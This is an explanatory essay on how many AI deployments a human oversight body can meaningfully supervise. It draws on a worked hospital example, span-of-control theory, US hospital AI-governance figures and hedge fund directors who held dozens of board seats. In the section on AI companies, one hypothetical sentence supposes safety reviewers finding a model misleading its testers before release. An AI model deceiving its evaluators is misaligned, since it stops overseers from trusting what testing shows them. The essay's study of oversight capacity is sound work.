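# How Many AI Deployments Can One Oversight Body Supervise?

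## What does an oversight body do for one AI deployment?

An AI oversight body is a group of people with the duty and the power to review uses of artificial intelligence and to change, restrict or stop them. It may be called an ethics board, review committee or safety council, among other names, and it may sit inside or outside the company or public agency that runs the AI. Its members have a fixed number of working hours, but the number of AI systems that come before them has no natural limit. A body with too many systems will at some point begin approving them without reviewing them. Nobody has measured where that point lies for AI. Researchers have studied bank supervisors, inspectorates and fund directors with dozens of board seats, but whether their findings apply to AI depends on what overseeing a single system involves.

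An oversight body supervises deployments. A deployment is an AI model put to a particular use, with its own instructions, tools, data and users. It runs on a base model, a trained model that can support one or many deployments. For example, a hospital might license one language model and use it to draft discharge letters, answer patients' messages and search treatment guidelines. The hospital then has one base model and three deployments, which can fail in different ways. A discharge letter might leave out a drug, or a message might reassure a patient who should have called an ambulance. A committee responsible for one model may therefore have to supervise three deployments or three hundred.

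The bodies vary too. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) gives DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee as an example of an internal review board. The committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. A hospital AI committee is typically a mix of clinicians, technical staff and safety officers who decide which tools doctors may use on patients. An outside auditor is a firm that examines a model or a company's governance for a fee. It counts as an oversight body only if a launch depends on its approval, since otherwise it can find a fault but cannot stop the launch. The US Food and Drug Administration, a regulator, decides whether medical devices containing AI may go on sale and can order recalls.

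Schuett and colleagues' 2023 guide for AI companies is still a good inventory of the choices involved in setting up a board. A company has to decide the board's responsibilities, legal form, membership, voting rules and resources. The responsibilities can include advising the company's directors, interpreting its ethics principles, overseeing model releases, supporting risk assessments and hearing whistleblowers. Only some of this work is reviewing deployments, so other duties may take up part of a board's time before it has any deployments to review. An external board is more independent and could serve several companies at once, building up expertise and spreading its costs, but it may take longer to learn how a company works internally. An internal board gets information more easily, but senior management can dissolve it.

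The surveyed boards had between 7 and 22 members, and none of the external ones seemed to require full-time work. The AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, held two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between. Google's short-lived external advisory council planned on four.

### One deployment through a year

One example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is a radiology tool. It analyses head CT scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient has a haemorrhage, a bleed that can kill within hours. Suppose a hospital run by the US government uses this tool and has an AI committee. The rules would come from the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A year might go as follows.

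In January the radiology department files a request describing the model, the vendor, the data and the people who will use the tool. Staff enter this information in an inventory of AI uses, which federal agencies have to update every year. The committee does not need to spend any time on intake.

The next step is the risk rating. Under the federal rules, as summarised by the National Law Review, an AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* lists patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment among the uses presumed to be high-impact. A junior staff member can apply that rule to the CT tool in five minutes. The committee spends its own time on borderline cases and on departments that argue their tool is an exception.

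The pre-launch review takes most of the time. The rules require testing before deployment and an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, expected benefit and performance. Engineers and radiologists can test the tool on old scans and write up the results. Someone then has to read the results and ask how many bleeds the tool missed, whether those were mostly small, whether it did worse on the older scanner, and what an emergency doctor will do at three in the morning when it flags nothing. The Executive Office of the President also requires an independent review of high-impact uses before an official accepts the risk. Staff can prepare that review, but if the committee is the independent reviewer, it has to make the judgment itself.

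In March the committee approves the tool with conditions: a radiologist still reads every scan, the department reports missed bleeds monthly, and use stops if misses exceed an agreed number. Only the members can deliberate and vote, but they can, and probably should, leave drafting the conditions to staff.

Monitoring then runs all year, and the committee does almost none of it. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into layers. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report as it happens. A system designer watches many cases together for drift, the slow loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change, and retrains the model if necessary. A compliance officer uses patient reports to enforce the rules, and may insist on retraining. The committee reads a summary of their findings, perhaps once a quarter, which saves it a great deal of time but makes it wholly dependent on other people's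 reports.

Suppose that in July the tool misses a bleed and the patient goes home. Staff can reconstruct what happened, but the members have to decide whether the conditions failed and whether to pause the tool. Federal agencies must have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that performs badly until they have fixed it, and must stop using it if no proper fix exists. Incident reviews are hard to fit into a fixed meeting schedule because the members may need to decide before the next meeting.

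In September the vendor releases a new version of the model. The March approval was based on tests of the old version, which staff can rerun on the new one. If the results match, a short decision by the chair may be enough. If the new version behaves differently, the committee does something close to another pre-launch review. In December the hospital moves to a competitor's product. Staff confirm that the old tool is off and that no other system still relies on its scores, and the committee closes the file.

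Staff can do some of this work, if the body has any. Schuett and colleagues describe how the Policing Project, an outside group, ran meetings, did research and drafted reports for Axon's board. A board without such help has to do these tasks itself, on top of its deliberations.

### Meaningful supervision and formal approval

Two committees could review the CT tool very differently and leave identical paperwork saying they "approved with conditions". One might ask for the results from the older scanner, find them poor and keep the tool off that machine. The other might receive a ninety-page file the evening before the vote and simply vote yes.

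Supervision is meaningful when the body has enough information, time, skill and authority to find a serious fault and change the outcome. Researchers define oversight in similar terms. Gaube and colleagues write that an overseer who intervenes needs the understanding to recognise when action is necessary and the control to carry it out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which is about research inside AI companies rather than deployments, similarly describes oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it.

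Missing information is the hardest failure for a board to notice, because most of what the board knows comes from the people it supervises. Schuett and colleagues note that a company may withhold facts, overemphasise the convenient ones, deliver information late or bury it in long documents. A board can investigate for itself, but that is slow, so a board without enough time will soon lack information too. The board also needs the right skills. Lawyers and ethicists may be excellent at asking whether a use is fair but unable to tell a sound test from a rigged one.

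Oversight bodies vary widely in their authority. In 2023 the only ethics board able to make binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's content decisions. Other boards had to rely on persuasion, publicity or the threat of resignation. In 2022 nine of the eleven members of Axon's board resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. More hours per deployment would have made no difference in that case, because the company didn't submit the plan to the board.

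The test should also include a record of decisions that changed a deployment. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That is the right standard, but it is nearly useless to a single hospital, where serious failures are hopefully too rare to count. Refusals, added conditions and forced redesigns are easier to see, though they are imperfect evidence. A committee that rarely changes anything may be inattentive, or departments may have learned to bring it only well-prepared proposals. Still, a body that has handled two hundred deployments should be able to name at least one that it changed, or explain why it can't.

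Formal approval without these conditions can be worse than no approval. It makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they count on the board to do it, which would be especially bad where the board can manage only a sanity check. They have not measured this effect, but it is the main reason to worry about a body that takes on too much, because overload weakens the body's own review and perhaps the earlier reviews by other teams.

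### Span of control

Management writers have argued for a century about how many people one manager can direct, a number called the span of control. Lyndall Urwick, a British management consultant, gave the best-known answer, which is five subordinates, or at most six, if their work interlocks. The arithmetic behind it comes from a 1933 paper by V. A. Graicunas, a consultant in Paris. Urwick helped him with the paper, according to *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* (Nickols, 2011), and it reached a wider audience through *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937).

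Graicunas's point was that managers undercount. A manager with two subordinates, Dick and Harry, thinks of two relationships. But Dick behaves differently when Harry is in the room, and the manager also has to bear in mind what each thinks of the other. For n subordinates, Graicunas counted:

- n direct relationships, one with each person;
- n(n − 1) cross relationships, since Dick's view of Harry differs from Harry's view of Dick;
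- n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) group relationships, one for each person in the company of every possible combination of the others.

These add up to n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1) relationships for n subordinates. Four subordinates give 44 relationships, five give 100, six give 222 and twelve give 24,708. Going from four subordinates to five increases the workforce by 25 per cent and the number of relationships by 127 per cent.

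The sum is correct, but it doesn't establish the limit, because it counts possible relationships rather than the time a manager spends on them. Graicunas reached a ceiling of five, "most probably, only four", by assuming that one person can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships. Those are exactly the figures for four subordinates, so he assumed the limit he was trying to establish. The evidence since then is thin and doesn't support a universal number. Meier and Bohte (2003), in *Span of Control and Public Organizations*, found almost no research on what determines spans or what difference they make. They blame this partly on a 1946 attack by Herbert Simon, who called the management principles of the day ambiguous and contradictory. They also cite Joan Woodward's study of British industry, in which chief executives had a median of six direct subordinates, while first-line supervisors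 in mass production averaged 50 and sometimes had up to 90.

Graicunas's chapter in Gulick and colleagues could explain the 50, because it makes an exception for subordinates whose work is unconnected. A British general in the First World War had six officers reporting to him, but three of them led infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. The same was true of head offices with scattered subsidiaries. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) also exempts the lowest level of supervision, where workers repeat one operation and are controlled mostly through their output figures.

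Many AI deployments fall under this exception. The CT tool and the assistant that drafts discharge letters, for example, do not interact. Without the cross and group terms, Graicunas's formula reduces to n, so six deployments create six relationships to supervise instead of 222, and a hundred create a hundred. But if the CT tool's score feeds a second system that ranks patients in the emergency queue, a fault in the tool also affects the ranking, and the committee has a cross relationship to consider. Gaube and colleagues count such interdependencies among the new difficulties of overseeing AI. Still, an oversight body only has to consider the connections that exist, which will normally be far fewer than the full formula gives.

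The factors that widen or narrow a span do seem to carry over. Meier and Bohte take three from Luther Gulick, who edited the 1937 volume with Urwick: how varied the subordinates' functions are, how stable the organisation is, and how far apart its parts are. They tested these on 678 Texas school districts and found that all three matter, though their effects depend on the level of the hierarchy. Average spans also differed greatly by level, from 13.8 teachers per administrator to 2.4 school-level administrators per central-office administrator. By Gulick's reasoning, fifty copies of one CT tool should be easier to supervise than fifty unrelated tools, and a model that changes every month should be harder to supervise than one that stays the same.

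### A first capacity formula

If the load rises in a straight line, the simplest estimate of a body's capacity is a division:

span = available hours ÷ hours needed per deployment

A board of ten whose members each give two hours a week, the top of the lightest commitment that Schuett and colleagues describe, has 1,000 hours over fifty weeks. A deployment like the CT tool might need four hours of each member's time a year: two for the pre-launch review and the vote, one for an incident, and one for monitoring reports and the September update. Under these purely illustrative assumptions, each deployment uses 40 hours across the ten members, so the board can cover 25 deployments.

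Doubling the board to twenty members leaves its capacity at 25 deployments, because it has 2,000 hours but each deployment now uses 80. Schuett and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a board should grow with its caseload, but this works only if the members divide the cases among themselves. If panels of three were enough, the original ten members could cover 83 deployments, though seven of them would never have looked at any given one.

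The formula also assumes that the body spends its hours on oversight. Chan and colleagues stress that organisations with the capacity for oversight may still skip it out of negligence or to save money.

Even for a diligent body, the division leaves out three things. The first is shared work, the review that a body does once for several deployments. If the discharge letters, the patient messages and the guideline search run on one base model, a single round of tests on that model serves all three, and the true span is larger than the formula gives. The second is unequal risk, since the formula assigns the same four hours to a tool that transcribes staff meetings as to a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. The third is timing, because the formula uses a yearly total and hours can't move freely from a quiet month to a busy one. When the vendor updates the shared base model, every deployment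 built on it needs attention in the same week, and the board of ten has twenty hours that week.

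## How many AI systems do existing oversight bodies cover?

The board of ten in the worked example could cover 25 deployments, but some real committees are responsible for ten times as many. CommonSpirit Health, a chain of 150 American hospitals, had 260 AI tools in use in July 2026 and a single committee of 25 people to approve them. US hospitals provide the best evidence on such workloads, though sources rarely give figures for both tools and staff.

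### Requests and decisions

The most direct figures come from *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand*, a November 2025 press release from Elion, a company that helps hospitals choose technology. It reports that nearly three AI projects are submitted for every two that committees decide. Most health systems (groups of hospitals and clinics under one management) received four to six submissions a month, while half finished fewer than three decisions a month, so undecided requests pile up. Two-thirds involved 15 or more people in the work, but over 75% had the equivalent of two full-time staff or fewer to run it day to day.

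A health system that receives five submissions a month gets 60 a year and, at Elion's ratio, decides about 40. Two full-time staff work perhaps 3,600 hours a year between them, or 90 hours per decision if they handle only new requests. But they also have to look after the applications approved in earlier years, which are far more numerous. Elion's *Build an AI governance program that works* puts the average large US health system at 150 to 250 AI applications, up from fewer than 25 a decade ago. If the two staff spend half their time on new requests, they have nine hours a year for each of 200 existing applications.

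These figures may be unreliable. Elion sells a $695 governance playbook to the hospitals it describes as overwhelmed, and the estimate of 150 to 250 applications appears on the sales page without a source. The ratio of submissions to decisions comes from interviews with leaders at more than 20 prominent health systems and a survey whose sample size is missing from the press release. Health systems whose leaders agree to discuss AI governance probably use more AI than most, and may also have more governance.

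A larger survey had similar results, though its measure was vaguer. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*, the Healthcare Financial Management Association and a market research firm surveyed 233 health systems in 2025. They found that 88% used AI internally, but only 17% had both a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy. The 17% therefore excludes systems with mature governance but an incomplete strategy.

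### Two hospital systems in detail

*Avoiding Missteps*, the American Hospital Association's account of its July 2026 summit, gives the figures for CommonSpirit's committee. The committee has rejected 17 proposed uses. In one case, it dropped the vendor of an AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, because the vendor could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on patient data. The committee therefore passes the test of being able to name a decision it changed. It has rejected about one use for every fifteen live tools, but that ratio is hard to interpret because it leaves out any proposals that members approved only after changes.

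In an earlier interview, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI at CommonSpirit*, the company's chief information officer said it had about 230 live applications, up from about 160 two years before, and that the committee meets every two weeks. To look at each of today's 260 tools once a year, the committee would have to cover ten per meeting. If a meeting lasts two hours, which is a guess, that allows twelve minutes per tool and leaves no time for new proposals.

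The committee almost certainly doesn't work that way. CommonSpirit has a dashboard showing how many tools are live, how risky each one is, and how many projects are under review or rejected. Members can use it to pick out the few tools that need discussion, if someone keeps the risk ratings accurate. Neither account gives the number of staff who do this, which would be a better measure of the committee's capacity than its 25 seats.

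*How to Balance AI Adoption with Governance* (Wicklund, 2025) reported that Duke Health, a university hospital system in North Carolina, was investing in roughly 80 AI products. In January 2026 Duke Health listed a director and six team members in its AI evaluation and governance programme. That is roughly 11 products per person, but the seven include a communications director and a project planner. If only the four people with evaluation or oversight in their job titles review products, each has about 20. The product count is nine months older than the staff list, so the true number per person may be higher.

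Duke's central team shares the work with a clinical owner and a model owner who answer for each AI tool, according to *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026). Economou directs the programme. When staff flag a patient safety event as involving AI, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the governance team join the investigation. Part of the team's work after launch therefore grows with the number of reported incidents. A tool with few reports may take up very little of the team's time, whether it works well or its errors have gone unnoticed.

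### Before and after launch

Hospitals mostly review AI tools before they go live. In UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), a survey of more than two dozen health system leaders, 92% said their organisations evaluate outside vendors' AI before deployment. An evaluation could be anything from a formal testing protocol to a limited pilot, and only 44% had a dedicated platform for testing. UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group, has built such a platform and promotes it alongside the survey results.

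Checks become less consistent after launch. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) describes a July meeting in Los Angeles where about 50 health executives, academics and sponsors were confident about how hospitals approve tools but much less confident about who checks them eighteen months later. One leader cited radiology triage software, which moves urgent scans to the top of the list. Each tool brought physician training, compliance work and possible legal consequences for every missed notification. The business case that got the tool approved had included none of these.

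Peer-reviewed figures show a smaller gap. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2024 survey that about half of the country's non-federal acute care hospitals answered. Some 1,750 of them used predictive models, which estimate such things as a patient's risk of readmission. The shares of these hospitals that checked most or all of their models were:

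- 65.6% for accuracy on their own patients' data;
- 52.9% for bias;
- 53.3% for performance after deployment.

Monitoring is about 12 percentage points less common than accuracy testing. The difference between hospitals is much larger. While 46.7% of hospitals carried out all three checks on most or all of their models, 32.6% carried out none of them that widely, so the problem at those hospitals isn't limited to the period after launch.

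Even these figures may overstate how closely hospitals check their AI. One person, the one who knew most about health IT, answered for each hospital, and "monitoring" could mean anything from a weekly review of errors to a yearly glance at a chart. The survey also covered only predictive models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, a later paper, reports that generative AI is now the more common kind. Everson and colleagues found it in 61.1% of hospitals that widely carried out one of the three checks on their predictive models, compared with 40.2% of those that carried out all three and 28.2% of those that did none.

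In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, the people who do the monitoring most often complained that nobody had set aside time or resources for it. One radiologist did it voluntarily and without pay. Some hospitals provide an on-screen button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, but one participant objected that this depends on users clicking it. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) also judges that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

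Habit probably plays a part as well. Departments want answers to their new requests, but nobody asks about a tool that has run for two years without complaint. Official guidance has a similar emphasis. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* cites a review of 25 clinical AI frameworks, which covered planning more often than later action. Bryan Health, one of the health systems that Joyce and colleagues describe, has five specialist groups, each with a twelve-question assessment for proposed tools, but was still defining its criteria for post-launch oversight.

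Monitoring can be intensive where a hospital pays for it. WellSpan Health, which has nine hospitals and 21 AI tools, uses an assistant called ANNA that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. AHA reports that a person reviews every interaction before WellSpan lets the system act more independently. At one minute per call, that would take about 2,300 hours a month, or about fifteen people working full-time, for one of the 21 tools. A committee could not supply those hours, so it can only insist that others do the reviews and then read the results.

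A hospital's official count of its AI tools is a minimum, because some AI never reaches a committee. Participants at the Los Angeles meeting pointed to AI features that vendors switch on inside finance and personnel software already under contract. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, expected that nearly every product a hospital buys would soon contain an AI model updated on the vendor's schedule, and that no health system would be able to monitor them all. Staff also bring in their own tools. When a moderator asked who would be tempted to use a favourite personal AI at work if they could get away with it, almost everybody raised a hand.

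### Agencies, regulators and AI companies

US federal agencies also count their AI uses in yearly inventories, so their leaders can see how many they are responsible for. But the inventories don't list the hours people spent reviewing those uses, so an agency with a long list could have a large review staff or hardly any.

Regulators and government testing institutes oversee different units. The Food and Drug Administration authorises a device as a product, regardless of how many hospitals install it. A testing institute examines base models, each of which may underlie thousands of deployments. An institute could have several testers for each model, and its ratio of staff to models would look far better than any hospital's, but those testers would be doing a different job and might never see a hospital's discharge letters.

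Safety reviewers inside AI companies likewise deal with a few very important models. If they found a model misleading its testers a month before its planned release, and the company shelved it, that would be meaningful supervision. It would also show what reviewers can do when a single decision gets a lot of attention.

It wouldn't show how many releases the same people could handle. To work that out, the company would have to count the models those people reviewed over the year, including the ones they approved, and the hours they spent on each.

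### Systems per reviewer

Only two of the hospital examples allow even a rough calculation of systems per full-time reviewer.

| Body | AI systems | People | Meetings | Systems per full-time reviewer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical large US health system | 150–250 | Two or fewer full-time staff | Not given | At least 75–125 | Elion |
| Duke Health | About 80 | Seven staff, of whom perhaps four review | Not given | 11–20 | Wicklund; Duke Health |
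| CommonSpirit Health | 260 | 25 committee members; staff not given | Every two weeks | Unknown | AHA; Becker's Hospital Review |
| WellSpan Health | 21 | Not given | Not given | Unknown | AHA |

The figures are too uncertain to show that Duke supervises its AI several times as closely as a typical system. Elion's row combines a staffing figure from its survey with an unsourced count of applications, and the two may describe different hospitals. The staff Elion counted run the governance programme and may spend much of their week scheduling meetings and collecting forms. Duke's range depends on a guess based on job titles.

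The systems differ as much as the staff do. CommonSpirit's 260 tools serve up to 150 hospitals, and a tool that two hospitals use on different scanners and patients may be two deployments, though the dashboard shows one. A count of "applications" can include both billing software that needs an hour of attention a year and a diagnostic tool that needs forty. CommonSpirit has about ten tools per member of its oversight body, but this ratio is a poor measure of workload because members serve part-time and may all consider the same proposal.

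Intermountain Health, with 33 hospitals, doesn't fit in the table because it has no separate AI committee. Its chief executive wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee, and teams in each area of the business approve tools, with a target of 30 days from idea to decision. Its reviewers may be more or less stretched than CommonSpirit's, but Intermountain would have to record the hours each team spends on AI to find out.

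## What happened when fund directors sat on dozens of boards?

Investment fund directors are an older example of overseers with spans as wide as the hospital committees'. Some professional directors have sat on the boards of more than a hundred funds at once, and lawyers, journalists and economists disagree about whether anyone can do that properly.

A fund is usually a company with money but no staff. A manager chooses the investments, an administrator keeps the accounts and calculates what each share is worth, and an auditor checks the accounts. The directors supervise these firms on behalf of the investors. *Hedge Fund Boards and the Market for Independent Directors* (Clifford, Ellis and Gerken, 2017) lists the directors' main duties at hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy people. The directors approve the manager's contract and fees, help appoint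 the auditor and the administrator, and decide matters where the manager's interests may differ from the investors'. For example, a fund may own a loan that nobody has traded for a year. The manager earns more if the loan is valued highly, so a director should ask who valued it and how.

Serving on a hedge fund's board takes much less time than serving on an ordinary company's board, so it pays less. A hedge fund director earns $10,000 to $30,000 a year per fund, compared with about $227,000 for a director of a typical Fortune 500 company.

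Directors end up with many funds in two ways. Some sell their services to dozens of unrelated managers, much as an outside body might review AI for many companies. Others sit on a board that covers all of one manager's funds, which is closer to an AI company's internal review board. Directors in the first group have to learn how each manager works but can do without any one of them, while those in the second know their only manager well but depend on it entirely.

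### The Cayman directors

The best-known count of board seats that directors held across many fund managers comes from a November 2011 *Financial Times* investigation. The Cayman Islands were then home to about two-thirds of the world's hedge fund industry, and the paper's reporters went through thousands of US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filings, according to Chittum in the Columbia Journalism Review.

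Later accounts of the investigation give different totals. Tax Justice Network's *Cayman directors* (2011) quotes the newspaper as reporting that at least four people held more than 100 seats each, 14 had more than 70, and one had appeared on the boards of 567 Cayman entities. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Bureau Recommends* puts the highest total at 247 and mentions "a further 14" people with more than 70 seats.

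Lowe (2012), in *How many times can I do this?*, a barrister's article on fund directors' duties, dates the 567 figure to 2006. The 247 is probably the highest total at the time of the investigation, then, though it may belong to a different person from the 567. The 14 people with more than 70 seats most likely include the four with more than 100, since the quoted text doesn't contain the word "further".

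A director working a full-time year of 1,800 hours could give each of 567 entities about three hours, less than each board member gave the CT tool in the earlier example. With 247 seats, the director could give each about seven hours, and with 100 seats, 18 hours. Lowe reports that a New York court criticised the director with 567 seats for spending only "a little time" or a "few hours" on Beacon Hill, a fund that collapsed. In reply, the newspaper heard that investors had praised the director's firm for its work after the fraud came to light. This did not reassure Lowe, because directors are supposed to do more than react.

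But the number of seats a director holds is a poor measure of work. *How can one Independent Director serve 567 hedge funds?* (Knab, 2011) quotes Greg Bennett, a Cayman director, who points out that 20 funds under one manager share their controls, their service providers and often their strategies. A single legal entity can also contain many separate portfolios, each effectively a fund. Clifford and colleagues describe another common structure, in which investors put money into one offshore company that passes it to a second, which does all the trading. A director of both holds two seats but has only one set of trades to oversee. This is a good reason to count hours as well as seats, as Ireland's fund regulator does.

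People in the industry disagreed about how many board seats one director could handle. Tooker, who runs a company that supplies directors, thought in *Directorship Capacity* that one person could serve 25 to 35 managers and hold over 100 seats "to a very high standard". Kevin Ryan, a former head of hedge fund research at the bank ABN Amro, told the *Financial Times* that someone with hundreds of funds could not physically attend more than a tiny share of the board meetings. In a 2011 survey that Clifford and colleagues cite, most fund managers and investors said a director should have no more than 20 to 30 seats. None of these opinions came with a measurement of how well directors supervised.

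### Weavering

The most famous Cayman case of neglectful directors had nothing to do with overload. Collas Crill's *Cayman Islands Court of Appeal untangles directors in the case of Weavering* (2015) reports that the Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund grew more than 19-fold on paper between 2005 and 2008. The fund was actually losing heavily, and it collapsed in 2009. Its manager, Magnus Peterson, had inflated its value with worthless interest rate swaps, most of them with a dormant company that he controlled.

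In *Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Peterson and Ekstrom* (2011), the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands ordered the fund's two directors, Peterson's brother and his elderly stepfather, to pay $111 million for wilfully neglecting their duties. Lowe recounts that the judge concluded Peterson had chosen them to look the other way.

The judgment also set out a fund director's duties. Directors may leave the daily work to the manager and the administrator, but they can't assume that each firm is doing its job. They must keep checking that the manager follows the strategy described to investors, read the accounts "in an inquisitorial manner", question the auditor and administrator, and make sure that some firm is responsible for every task. A director who worked this way at Weavering would probably have asked who the other party to the swaps was.

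In February 2015 the Court of Appeal overturned the award. According to Conventus Law (2015), the judges agreed that the two directors had been negligent but found that they had believed they were complying with their duties. Their negligence therefore fell short of "wilful neglect or default", and the fund's rules protected directors from paying for anything less. Such clauses are common, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. An overloaded director who honestly thinks a few hours a year are enough may therefore never have to pay for the resulting losses.

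Ogier's *Weavering Litigation* (2015) calls the appeal ruling the leading Cayman authority on directors' supervisory duties. Lowe, writing before the appeal, thought no director with several dozen board seats could perform those duties alone. He also doubted that the law let directors delegate them to a support team, because the duty to supervise is personal. If he was right, hundreds of funds had directors who could not lawfully do the job they were paid for. Of the researchers cited here, only Clifford and colleagues have data on whether those funds came to more harm than others.

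### Evidence from 5,126 hedge funds

Clifford and colleagues studied the boards of 5,126 hedge funds between 2009 and 2013, using electronic filings from a new rule that made funds report their directors to the SEC. Nearly all the funds were registered offshore. They had 1,573 outside directors, who did not work for the manager. Many worked for directorship firms, which employ several directors and supply them to funds.

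| Funds per outside director | Share of outside directors | Share of outside seats | Work for a directorship firm | Serve beside a colleague from the same firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 67.6% | 17.9% | 19.8% | 7.0% |
| 4–20 | 24.8% | 30.7% | 53.9% | 21.1% |
| 21 or more | 7.5% | 51.4% | 81.1% | 42.4% |

Just over half of the seats belonged to 7.5% of the directors. The average outside director sat on 6.5 boards, but the average outside seat was held by someone who sat on 41. Studies of ordinary companies usually define a busy director as one with three or more board seats.

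To test whether these directors did any good, Clifford and colleagues searched SEC proceedings up to November 2015 and found 92 cases of fraud at funds in their sample. They used the case details to date each fraud. They then tested whether a board's make-up in one quarter predicted fraud in the next, controlling for the fund's size, minimum investment and several other traits. Funds with what the researchers call reputable independent directors were 83% less likely to commit fraud.

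The authors counted directors as independent if they served funds of more than one manager and did no other work for the fund, such as legal advice. Someone with two seats could qualify, so the 83% does not compare directors who have forty seats with directors who have three. In a closer test, the authors replaced the yes-or-no measure with the number of seats that a board's outside directors held at other managers' funds, and found that more outside seats went with less fraud. But they fitted a single steady trend, which can't reveal a point after which extra seats do harm.

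Selection effects could explain much of the difference. Clifford and colleagues found that managers with a record of regulatory violations tended to hire directors with fewer other clients, while funds with higher returns tended to hire busier ones. Busy directors may therefore have joined funds that were already more honest. A manager planning a fraud also has good reason to avoid an outsider with a reputation to protect, and may prefer to appoint relatives, such as a brother or stepfather.

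Resignations could add to the effect. A director who grows suspicious may leave, and if nobody independent remains, any fraud in the following quarters is counted among funds without an independent director. The difference would appear even if supervision were equally good in both groups.

The study tested some of these explanations. For funds with detailed records, the main results held after controlling for the auditor, who valued the assets, and changes of administrator. There was also no sign that frauds took longer to discover at funds with independent directors. They lasted 14 quarters on average, compared with 17 at other funds, though frauds that nobody ever detected are missing from both averages. The study had no set of funds that gained or lost a busy director by chance, because too few directors died during the period and no new rule forced any changes. The 83% figure therefore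 can't be used to estimate how much safer a fund would become by hiring one of these directors.

Even so, selection may be useful to investors. If busy directors turn away suspicious funds, investors can use a director's presence to help judge a fund, even if the director does little after joining. An outside AI body could build a similar reputation by refusing doubtful clients, but refusing them would not help the people affected by their deployments.

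A harsher reading is that funds choose busy directors because such directors won't have time to look closely. Clifford and colleagues call this the "rubber-stamp" hypothesis and give several reasons to doubt it. One is that Cayman law lets a manager fill the board with two insiders, so a manager who wants to avoid supervision doesn't need to pay an outsider. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a famous director might reassure investors who never ask how many other boards that director sits on. According to Lowe, few investors before the financial crisis expected offshore directors to do more than sign the occasional document.

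The hiring figures are better evidence. For directors with one to three seats, each additional seat raised the odds of gaining another in the next quarter by about 60%, compared with 15% for those with four to twenty seats and 2% above twenty. If funds wanted directors who would not scrutinize them, demand should have kept climbing. The levelling off suggests that funds, or the directors themselves, considered how many boards a director could handle. However, the researchers chose the cut-off at twenty, so the levelling off could start at a different number.

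Some managers take bigger risks after a poor first half of the year, hoping to earn their performance fee by December. Funds whose directors held more board seats elsewhere tended to show less of this increase in risk, but just having an independent director made no clear difference.

The other test covered funds that stopped investors from withdrawing money, most of them during the financial crisis. Over the next two years, funds with an outside director earned about two percentage points more per quarter than funds with only insiders. But the study has no count of the other seats each director held during this period. With that count, the crisis would have been the best available test of a wide span, because a large share of a busy director's funds would have needed attention in the same few months.

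### How the busiest directors managed

Clifford and colleagues attribute the large portfolios partly to how similar the work is from fund to fund. Hedge funds invest in very different things, but their directors deal with the same worries about valuation, fees and favoured investors. A director who has read fifty reports from one administrator can read the fifty-first quickly and will notice if something is missing. Funds seem to value this familiarity. They were about twice as likely to hire a director who already had experience with their administrator, and five times as likely to hire one who had worked with their manager.

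Reputation gives busy directors a reason to use that knowledge. A director with one client may keep quiet to keep the fee, but one with forty clients loses little by resigning from a fund and risks serious damage to their reputation if caught neglecting it. Investors also seem to respond when directors leave. When an independent director left and the fund found no replacement, investors withdrew 4.7% of its capital on average in that quarter. As the authors acknowledge, investors may have been reacting to the same bad news as the director, but that would still mean the director had noticed the problem and acted on it.

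The directorship firms probably matter most for the question of how much one overseer can supervise. DMS, the largest one based in the Cayman Islands, had over 200 employees and served more than 800 funds. Its directors shared support staff and software for checking trades and valuations, and some sat on boards in pairs to divide the work. A DMS director with a hundred seats therefore relied on a large team.

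DMS had about one employee for every four funds, or roughly 450 hours of staff time per fund each year. Some of those employees surely handled payroll and reception, so less time than that went to review. Still, even Duke Health has about 11 AI products per team member. On these rough figures, the notorious Cayman directors had far more help per fund than hospital committees have per tool.

### One board for all of a manager's funds

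American mutual funds, which are open to ordinary savers, usually have the second arrangement. A unitary board oversees all of one manager's funds, which together are called a fund family. Some larger families instead have cluster boards, which each oversee a group of funds, such as all the bond funds. The Independent Directors Council's *Overview of Fund Governance Practices, 1994–2024* found that 88% of the families it surveyed in 2024 had unitary boards and the other 12% had cluster boards.

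The average independent director oversaw 61 funds in 2024, up from 26 in 1998. The median was 31, down from a peak of 40 in 2016, so a few very large fund families raise the average considerably. The council that runs the survey belongs to the industry's trade association, and the participating families change between surveys, but those families had almost 9,000 funds in 2024, so the figures are probably close.

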